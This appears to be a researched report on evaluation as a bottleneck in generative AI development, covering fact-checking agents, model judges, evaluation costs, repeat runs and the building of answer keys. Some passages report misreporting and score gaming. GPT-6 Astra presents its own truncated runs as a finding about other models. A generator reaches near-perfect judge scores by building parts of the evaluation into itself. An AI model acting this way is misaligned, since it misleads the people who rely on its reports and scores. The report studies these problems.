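# Evaluation as a bottleneck in generative AI development, and whether fact-checking agents improve accuracy

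## What evaluation means for generative systems, and what a fact-checking agent is

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or sound in response to a request. An evaluation is a repeatable procedure that scores a system's outputs so that its developers can compare versions. A fact-checking agent, or checker for short, is a component that uses a language model to look for evidence for or against each statement in an output, and then accepts, flags or corrects the statement. Developers add checkers because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Only an evaluation can show whether a checker helps, and the evaluation often depends on a language model too, sometimes the same one the checker uses.

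Scoring is simple for a classifier, a system that sorts each input into one of a few categories. To score a spam filter, for example, people label a few thousand messages by hand as spam or not spam, and a short script counts how often the filter's labels match theirs. The hand-made labels are the ground truth, the answers that the evaluators treat as correct. These labels can contain mistakes, and when one is wrong, the script counts a correct answer as an error.

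Multiple-choice exams for language models work in much the same way. In *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a body of nine countries and the European Union) separates such exams from open-ended evaluations, which have many possible correct responses. Asked for a report on a city's housing policy, a generator (the model or system that produces the output to be checked) could write any of thousands of acceptable ones, and no answer key could list them all. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, explain that when search systems write their own answers, many paraphrases may be equally valid and nobody can assess all of them by hand, yet a single changed word can ruin a good one. In a long report the only error may be one clause on the twelfth page, so a person or a program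 has to read the whole text to find it.

### The development loop

Developers improve a generator by repeating a short cycle. For example, a team may sell a research assistant, a program that searches the web and writes long, cited reports. A developer might swap in a new model or rewrite an instruction in the harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a workflow. The team then runs the old and new versions on the same test requests, grades the reports, compares the scores and decides whether to keep the change. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes a version of this cycle for managers, "Specify, Measure, Improve", which starts one step earlier, with defining what a great output is.

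Grading limits how fast this cycle can run. Suppose rewriting the instruction takes ten minutes, generating 50 reports with each version takes an afternoon, and a specialist needs two hours to check one report. Grading all 100 reports for a single comparison then takes 200 hours, about five weeks of one person's work, so a faster programmer or model would save almost no time.

The team could grade fewer reports, but chance would then affect the score more. If a system passes 80 percent of its tasks on average and the test has 100 tasks, the score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a true gain of 2 or 3 points is hard to tell from luck. Quadrupling the number of tasks only halves that error. Outputs also vary from run to run, so *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends several attempts at each task. According to the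 guide, teams without evaluations wait for users to complain and cannot distinguish a real decline from noise.

Even a reliable score may give the team little to act on. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, which is about coding agents, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe developers who run a large benchmark, see the total change by a few points and have no idea why. They recommend adding small checks of single behaviours, such as whether an agent ran a web search before answering a question about today's weather. These checks finish in seconds, but they don't replace large benchmarks, since an agent can run the search and still get the weather wrong.

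A grader can also be consistently wrong, and repeating the test will not reveal the error. Anthropic describes an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results varied randomly and could not be reproduced exactly. After fixes and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 percent. The harness may explain part of the rise, but a team that trusted the first score would have tried to fix a model that mostly worked.

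Code of that kind is the cheapest grader, while human experts are the most trusted and the slowest. A model judge, which is a language model that grades outputs in an evaluation, falls between them. For reports and other free text, it is often the only grader fast enough to avoid delaying development. Model judges also make mistakes, so the International Network's guide tells testers to validate their scores against human judgements on a representative sample. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

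### A paragraph with a false date

Suppose a generator writes the following:

The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco with Marin County. It opened to traffic in 1933. Its main span is 4,200 feet long, and its towers rise 746 feet. It held the record for the longest suspension span until 1964.

The paragraph contains five claims, which are statements that can be true or false and that a checker can examine separately. Four are true. The other is false because the bridge opened in 1937, not in 1933, when construction began. The base error rate, the share of claims that are false before any checking, is therefore 20 percent.

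A typical checker is a language model with a search tool and a page of instructions. The instructions in *EAVer* (2026), for instance, tell the model to split a text into claims, state its confidence in each, search where it is unsure and then give verdicts. If the model were highly confident in all five claims about the bridge, it would judge them without searching, and its verdict on the date would depend only on its memory.

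Suppose a checker flags the date and also, wrongly, the height of the towers. Its detection rate, the share of false claims that it flags, is one out of one. Its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, is one out of four. Neither rate means much when it comes from a single paragraph. The two also have to be read together, because a checker that flagged every sentence would have a perfect detection rate. The base error rate matters too. In a text where only one claim in 100 is false, a false-alarm rate of 25 percent would produce about 25 mistaken flags alongside the one real error.

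The verdicts a checker can give also affect these numbers. *OpenFC* (2026) gives its checker four: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, fails to resolve it, or contains material conflicts. The checker in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) has only "supported" and "unsupported", and may consult only Wikipedia. It must use "unsupported" both for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and for claims on which it finds nothing. If the height of the towers were missing from the pages it opened, it would give the height the same verdict as the false date. Anyone who reads "unsupported" as "false" would then count the correct height as an error.

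### Measuring an output and changing it

A checker can measure a system's accuracy or change its output. In an evaluation, it reads the finished paragraph and records one error in five claims but leaves the text alone, so a reader would still see 1933. The Wikipedia checker just described works this way. Inside a product, a checker changes the output before the user sees it, here by replacing 1933 with 1937, deleting the sentence or sending the paragraph back to the generator. Many systems already include a step like this. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) mentions coding agents that write a patch and then review it, and medical assistants that advise on a symptom and then check whether the advice included the right safety warnings.

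The same model with the same instructions can both correct a product's reports and measure their accuracy, but the resulting scores are misleading. Suppose that a batch of reports contains 100 false claims and that the checker inside the product finds and corrects 60, leaving 40. If the team uses the same checker to measure the corrected reports, the checker will find few or none of those 40 because it has already accepted them. The measured error rate will fall to nearly zero, although the true rate has fallen by only 60 percent.

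Dietz, Zendel and colleagues showed the effect on real systems. They took search systems submitted to a 2024 track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is. Human assessors' labels confirmed that the reordered results were better. But when Umbrela also scored the results, twelve systems got above 0.95 out of 1, while the human labels gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed about which system was better in 18 percent of pairs of reordered systems, more than twice the share for the original systems. Report-writing systems can have the same problem. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) got near-perfect scores from a model judge by building parts of the evaluation into the generator.

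Using a different model as the judge removes only part of the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. A judge that shares a generator's mistake marks it as correct, and the judges in this study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

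A stronger judge helps only when it is much more capable than the generator. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, picked the better of two of its own revised answers 67.6 percent of the time, while a much stronger judge did so 80.8 percent of the time on the same pairs. On answers from a larger model, the outside judge scored 54.6 percent and the model itself 54.4 percent, both little better than chance. It is also not reassuring when a model agrees with itself on a second look. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, across ten models, those most consistent with themselves were also more prone to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

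Access to evidence seems to matter more than who built the judge. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) measured how strongly several judges' errors correlated with a generator's bias in grading its own work. The correlation was 0.36 for a judge running on the same model with instructions to be adversarial, and 0.05 for a checker that retrieved information. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had three models answer questions from passages with planted errors, then had the same three judge every answer against the original passages. Judges caught the planted errors in their own model's answers at almost the same rate as the other judges did, with a difference of half a percentage point, well within chance. That result covers only errors contradicted by a passage the judge was given, which are easier to catch than a false date that nobody has looked up.

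### Truth, source support and quality

Whether an output is true, whether its cited sources support it, and whether it is good are separate questions. Suppose the sentence about the bridge cites a travel page that also gives 1933 as the opening year. The source supports the claim, but both are wrong. If the year is corrected to 1937 and the citation stays, the claim is true but its source contradicts it. A history page saying that work began in 1933 would be accurate and on topic, but it would support neither version. Even an accurate, well-sourced paragraph about the bridge's dimensions is a poor answer to a question about its tolls.

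Selvam and Ghosh planted errors in passages to create claims that were false but supported by the source. In one passage, they changed a 48 percent rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games to 35 percent. A model that read only the altered copy and answered "35 percent" gave a wrong answer that its source supported.

Studies of citations mostly measure whether the source supports the claim, even when they call it something else. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. The links from the leading commercial models worked at least 94 percent of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80 percent of the time, but the cited page supported the specific claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. The study calls this rate of support "factual accuracy", but its grader compared each claim only with the cited page, so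 a true claim missing from that page scored zero. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for business research, goes further and labels any finding without a citation "unfactual".

In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to records that exist and judged that 37.4 percent fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7 percent partly supported it, and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. The judges were language models that read only titles and abstracts, so some of the papers rated as partial support may fully support the claim in their full text. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to. It differs from the share of statements that are true, but it is useful because a reader who wants to verify a report starts from its citations.

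Overall quality is even less closely tied to accuracy. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine systems that write deep research reports, the long cited reports that an agent produces after many searches. LongCat-DeepResearch scored 7.8 points out of 100 higher than ChatGPT Deep Research on reasoning and 2.5 points lower on evidence, and their overall scores were within half a point of each other. Kimi's reports were the most readable and came third overall. *CompareDR* also tested whether checking claims against outside sources helped a model judge predict which of two reports people would prefer. The judge matched 69 of 80 human choices both with and without the results of those checks. The checks covered only selected claims, and 80 pairs is a small sample. Still, a team that tracked only reader preference could add a checker that corrects false dates and see no change in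 its score.

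## What it costs to run an evaluation

The cost of an evaluation is a multiplication:

cost = test cases × system versions × repeats × (cost of one run + cost of grading it)

Arize's *LLM evaluation costs*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, gives almost the same formula and notes that a team controls every term before release. Doubling any of the first three terms doubles the cost.

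Suppose a team wants to compare 20 variants of an assistant on 1,000 cases. A single attempt at each case already means 20,000 runs, and their price depends heavily on the model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, published the average cost of one task in its Intelligence Index, a mix of exam questions and agent work. At those prices the team would pay:

| Model | Cost per task | One attempt per case | Three attempts per case |
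|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | $800 | $2,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.99 | $19,800 | $59,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.78 | $35,600 | $106,800 |

Grading adds to the cost of running the models. A model judge that cost 5 cents per output would add $1,000 for every 20,000 outputs, which is more than the DeepSeek runs cost and a small fraction of what the Opus runs cost. A specialist who needed two hours per output would take 40,000 hours to grade the same number, or about 20 years of full-time work.

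Testers save money by repeating some tasks more than others. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in its November 2026 version, lists nine evaluations with 5,156 tasks. Each model answers 3,000 factual questions once, but gets three attempts at each of 66 command-line tasks and five at each of 100 questions about long documents. With all repeats included, the total is 6,252 attempts. The 91 long office tasks get one attempt each. Price is a likely reason, since Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) put the cost of one such task at $17.79 in July. A full run of an earlier version of the index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

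### The price of testing agents

Agents cost more to test than chatbots because a single task can take dozens of model calls, each of which processes the growing record of the work so far. In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected published evaluation costs. Their main example is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of many agents run under the same conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run.

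Few individual runs cost close to the average. By April 2026, one pass through GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, had cost from $7.80 to $2,829 on the leaderboard. For a set of 50 software bugs, the range was $4 to $1,600. Part of the spread comes from list prices. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (word fragments), and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. The harness also affects the cost because it determines how many tokens an agent reads and writes before it stops. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

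More expensive runs often scored no better. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in one harness cost $1,577 and solved 40 percent of the tasks, while GPT-5 in another cost $171 and solved 42 percent. Kapoor and colleagues also identified the models that gave the best accuracy for their price on each benchmark, and the most expensive model was among them on only one of the nine benchmarks. Raising a model's reasoning effort, which makes it write more before answering, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

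Those models date from 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index at a little over half the cost per task. By September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the two models had tied, with Astra costing about 40 percent as much as Fable 5.1. A higher cost sometimes does come with a better score. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored four points higher than Fable 5 and cost 20 percent more per task. A team therefore has to record cost alongside accuracy, or it may keep a variant that costs more without being more accurate.

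The dollar figures from 2025 are already out of date. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a team could match the leaderboard's 2025 results a year later for about $3,000. But Roodman measured mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of agent work may follow a different trend. Developers also rarely want last year's performance, and they test the newest models on longer tasks. Fable 5.1, for example, cost more per task than its predecessor even though Anthropic had cut one of its input prices by 75 percent.

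### When grading or training dominates the bill

In PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, estimated that a 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model cost $400, or $8,000 for the set. Grading added $66 a paper, or $1,320 for the set. Grading is expensive because the answer key has 8,316 criteria, and the AI judge checks each one in a separate call, rereading the paper, the grading rules and the most relevant files. The judge uses about 50 million input tokens per paper. Human experts needed tens of hours for the same job.

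With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost $830 a paper, or $16,600 for the set, about twice the cost of the attempts. o1 agreed with human graders only slightly more than the cheaper o3-mini did, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

OpenAI also released a cut-down version that grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. Running this version costs about $4,000, and grading costs $10 a paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so a good result on the cheaper test is weak evidence of a good result on the full one. Starace and colleagues recommend the cut-down version only as a rough first indication.

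Some evaluations cost more than training the system they test. Evaluating a model design on The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, requires training it from scratch on each dataset at five learning rates. This takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The total of 960 processor-hours costs about $2,400 at the rates Ghosh and colleagues assumed, compared with $30 for training the model once.

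Pythia is a family of 16 small language models, with 154 snapshots of each saved during training so that researchers could study how abilities develop. Testing all 2,464 snapshots can also cost more than training the models did. A single evaluation is still a minor expense for a leading model that cost $50 million or more to train.

### Why repeats cost so much

Most of the prices above cover one attempt per task. The agent has to redo the whole task on each attempt, so eight attempts cost eight times as much. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that running each task eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one agent's PaperBench evaluation from about $9,500 to more than $75,000.

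Teams need to repeat runs because scores vary from run to run, and for agents the variation is large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software bugs and found that single-pass scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain on this benchmark takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

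Repeated runs also measure whether an agent succeeds every time, which an average hides. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Ghosh and colleagues cite a drop from 60 percent success on a single attempt to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance on every attempt at every task would pass all eight less than 2 percent of the time, while one that always solved the same 60 percent of tasks and always failed the rest would stay at 60 percent. The 25 percent result therefore suggests that the agent handles some tasks reliably but many others only some of the time, so a customer who repeats a request may get a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time.

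Newer models have the same weakness. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and scheduling problems. On average, it solved about 40 percent of the easy problems per run, but it solved only 22 percent in all three runs. For the hard problems, the figures were 14 and 3 percent.

The overall score can look steady even when individual results change between repeats. In *AgentLens* (2026), overall scores from five repeats of a coding test had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. A team could save money by running everything a few times and then repeating only the unstable half. It would still have to recheck the stable half occasionally, because a new version may break something that used to work.

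### Cutting the bill

Evaluations that use large sets of fixed questions can often use far fewer and still rank models in nearly the same order. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) re-ranked models on random samples of the roughly 65,000 questions in the core of HELM, a suite from Stanford. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking, and even one in 400 sorted the models into the same small groups. The first few hundred questions had already established the order, and most of the rest only confirmed it. For a simple pass rate near 50 percent, cutting 65,000 questions to 650 raises the standard error from 0.2 to 2 percentage points, which is still small enough to separate two models that are ten points apart.

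Their method, Flash-HELM, first tests a new model on a sample of 20 questions. If the model's provisional rank is clearly low, testing stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set, so only the best models get the full test. On seven models not used to design the method, it cut computation by a factor of up to 200 and kept the ranks close to the originals. It does not preserve the exact order of the weaker models. It also cannot settle a close contest at the top, since even the full suite did not reliably identify the best model. Perlitz and colleagues also warn against saving money by dropping whole subject areas, which changed the ranking far more than dropping questions did.

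Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined eight agent benchmarks with between 45 and 307 tasks each, so a hundredfold cut would leave the smallest with less than one task. Each remaining task would still need a long and variable run. The ranking must also hold for agents with unfamiliar harnesses, not just for new models.

Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. The information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is 0.25 when half succeed and 0.09 when nine in ten do. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot distinguish between them. The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, which makes a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper; Ghosh and colleagues give the range as 2 to 3.5.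 The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from the full tests.

The filter preserves the order of agents much better than their scores, so it can show which agent is ahead but not reliably by how much. It also needs five to ten agents to have taken the full test first, and it fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a science programming test, only four of 65 tasks qualified. It is less clear whether the filter beats picking tasks at random. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites research in which random samples remained hard to beat, especially for new systems. Ndzomga found that random samples did well on average but that the worst had a correlation of only 0.54, which matters because a team trying to save money draws only one sample.

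Both methods are probably less useful to the team with 20 variants than these figures suggest. A public leaderboard includes both strong and weak agents, while the team's variants may differ by only one instruction and a point or two of accuracy. A difficulty filter would also discard the tasks that every past version solved, which are the ones that would show that a new variant had broken something.

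Another way to cut costs is to shorten each run. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent partway through a task, once more steps seem unlikely to change the result, and predicts the outcome from the work so far. This prediction can be wrong if the agent would have recovered later. Such recoveries matter because Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed when they corrected an error mid-run.

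Ghosh and colleagues expect sharing logs to save the most money. They estimate that using each expensive run just twice would save more than all the compression methods together. Laboratories, universities and auditors often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish a single accuracy figure without the detailed records. If they published every task's log in a common format, others could reuse the baseline and spend their money on new tests. But logs can go out of date, because some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found. Shared logs also don't help a team score a variant that nobody has run.

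## Why answer keys and grading rules take so long to build

Before a team can run an evaluation, it needs test cases, rules for grading outputs, and some outputs that people have already graded, to check whether the rules work. People do most of this work. Suppose the team with the research assistant has users and a folder of complaints, but no evaluation yet.

### Collecting the cases

Anthropic recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. So few tasks give only a rough score, but that is enough early in a product's life, when each change tends to have a large effect. A mature product needs more and harder tasks to detect the smaller gains that remain.

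A test built only from complaints is lopsided. If every task covers a case where the assistant failed to search the web, the team will probably end up with an assistant that searches for everything. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude and wrote some questions that need a search, such as ones about the weather, and some that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the instructions and the evaluation.

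It is also easy to write an unfair task. Anthropic gives an example from METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Several METR tasks asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes, so someone has to solve the task before any agent tries it.

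In specialised fields, collecting cases can take months. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents already had real users. Two teams had spent months collecting and labelling data because regulated fields offer little public data. A team that built voice agents could not use a standard test because every client needed different tools and localised dialogue. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe working with 14 specialist data companies to produce 206 benchmark tasks in fields such as chip design and law.

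### Reading the failures

Once the team has 50 requests, it generates 50 reports and someone reads them. hamel.dev's *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), part of a guide for developers, reports that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80 percent of development time on its authors' projects. It advises readers to expect most of the effort to go into understanding failures rather than automatic checks. This is one group's estimate, and it includes debugging the developers would have done anyway.

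The team has to read the outputs because a failing score can come from a mistake by the agent or an error in the grader. In a customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic judged the result better for the customer than the expected one.

At two hours per report, this first pass takes a specialist 100 hours.

### Why the rules change during grading

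Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people rarely manage to write their grading rules first and apply them once. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write grading rules, and watched nine practitioners use it to evaluate a model's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. GPT-4 suggested grading rules, and the participants edited them and then marked outputs as good or bad. For each rule, EvalGen chose the automatic check that agreed best with their marks.

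The participants kept changing their rules as they read. Two of them first required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike" and could not decide whether the rule against hashtags allowed this, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

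People need rules to grade outputs, but they work out the rules by grading, a problem Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. At least five of the nine participants in their study reinterpreted a rule partway through, and five wanted to add rules after seeing new kinds of errors.

An automatic check can hide the same ambiguity. Two participants had a rule against hashtags and received the same code, which checked for the # character. One only wanted the symbol gone, so the code worked. The other wanted the model to ignore hashtags entirely, and the code passed outputs that that participant considered wrong.

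The study was small, with nine volunteers who each had at most 40 minutes. Most of them also worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so some of the drift may reflect people learning an unfamiliar job. A team that knows its product would start with better rules but would still see outputs nobody had anticipated, especially after switching to a new model. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing rules found this useful, and one who had skipped that step suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first.

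A team that revises a rule after grading 30 reports has to recheck those 30, because their grades followed the old version. Otherwise it may do what one participant did and give outputs bad marks just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

A grader's standard can also drop while the written rules stay the same. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety contest, seven of them in one long evening. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level during the judging. One judge's experience with eight reports is weak evidence about graders in general, but a team can check for the problem with little effort by regrading a few early reports at the end.

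### Labelling and settling disagreements

Having a second person grade the same answers shows whether people interpret the rules the same way. People disagree even about simple labels. Pan and colleagues had three annotators sort short survey answers about industries into nine categories. The annotators' average agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fourth person settled the cases on which the three could not agree. Deciding whether a long report covers its subject well is harder, and Anthropic warns that experts may disagree about it.

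For the research assistant, the work might add up as follows:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| One specialist checks 50 reports | 100 |
| A second specialist checks the same reports | 100 |
| Both spend half an hour on each of 30 reports after a rule changes | 30 |
| Both spend half an hour discussing each of 10 disagreements | 10 |
| Total | 240 |

That is six weeks of work for one person to grade reports that the assistant wrote in an afternoon. Much of it also has to be redone for the next version of the assistant, which will write different reports. By contrast, the labels used to test a spam filter describe the messages, so they still apply when the filter changes. The team testing the assistant can reuse its requests and rules, but it needs new grades from people, or from a model judge that it has tested against human grades.

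Asking a model to justify its answers doesn't seem to help people grade them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether answers to competition-level maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance.

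Zhu and colleagues then used language models as the readers and compared justifications from seven models. The more accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on human preferences may be part of the cause, because it can make wrong answers sound more convincing. For one small model, readers who had first accepted a wrong answer caught the error 72 percent of the time after reading the justification, compared with 60 percent after the model had preference training. On factual questions, rewriting the justification with information from an outside fact-check made errors easier to spot.

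### Keeping the set useful

A finished test can quickly become obsolete. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to a September 2026 report by the technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, so the test can no longer measure whether the next model is better at mathematics.

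Scores become misleading even before they reach the maximum, because only the hardest tasks remain unsolved and a large improvement may barely change the total. Anthropic mentions Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's coding tests allowed only one attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, so the company had to build a new evaluation.

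Tasks that an agent reliably passes can still catch new faults. Anthropic suggests moving them into a separate set, where the score should stay near 100 percent and a drop means something has broken. The team then needs harder tasks to measure improvement. Published benchmarks also need checking. When Epoch reviewed eight in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

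Some answer keys go out of date because the facts change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its team wrote the benchmark answers and graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot.

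The chatbots answered many questions accurately, but some presented outdated information as current, and others gave one UK nation's rule as if it applied to all four. Graders can catch these errors only if the answer key specifies where each answer applies and someone updates it whenever a policy changes.

In *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, Dungee (2026) found that researchers have paid little attention to how news organisations should evaluate AI tools. Newsrooms first used AI mainly to produce content and aimed for 100 percent accuracy. They now also use it for work such as searching large datasets. No single set of measures fits every use, so a newsroom may need a different test for each one. Dungee advises newsrooms to define the problem and how staff will use the output before choosing a measure.

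### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

Epoch has also graded AI models by hand on its own work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A model's score was the share of items it met on the grading list Epoch would use for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

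Hong and colleagues count 65 percent as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or returned the work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A researcher who understood the experiment could see this mistake, which a grader could have accepted if it only checked whether the report matched the data.

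This test is also becoming less useful. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that work.

The second round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, took place in November. It again tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, the benchmark with 206 tasks.

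The gap of 17 points is uncertain because there are only 11 tasks. If they count equally, one task can change a model's average by up to 9 points. The grades also reflect what Epoch wants from its staff, and another employer might rank the models differently. But the difference from the index is plausible, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and in the first round the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. A company choosing a model to draft research would probably learn more from Epoch's hand grades than from its index.

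### Whether evaluation is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of a whole process. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, an undated letter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called evaluation a barrier to faster progress, particularly for applications that write free text. His example was deciding whether to add a fact-checking agent to a system with a research agent and a writing agent. When Ng used a model judge to score outputs, the results were sometimes too noisy to tell whether a change had helped.

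More recent sources describe the same difficulty. The research organisation RAND reports that expert grading is still slow and expensive, which limits large evaluations. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an announcement for a training session, claims that most teams shipping agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. It gives no figures, and Anthropic had an interest in attracting an audience.

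Yet many teams release products without a formal test. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of different versions in live use. Of the 31 developers who described their evaluation methods in a separate survey, 74 percent used human checking, 52 percent used model judges and 42 percent used fixed rules. The sample is small and dates from 2025, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks.

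These teams built agents despite a lack of tests, but that lack may have limited what they could build. In the same survey, 68 percent of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues suggest that this supervision partly makes up for weak evaluation. If so, the teams replaced some slow checking during development with daily human checks of the product's work.

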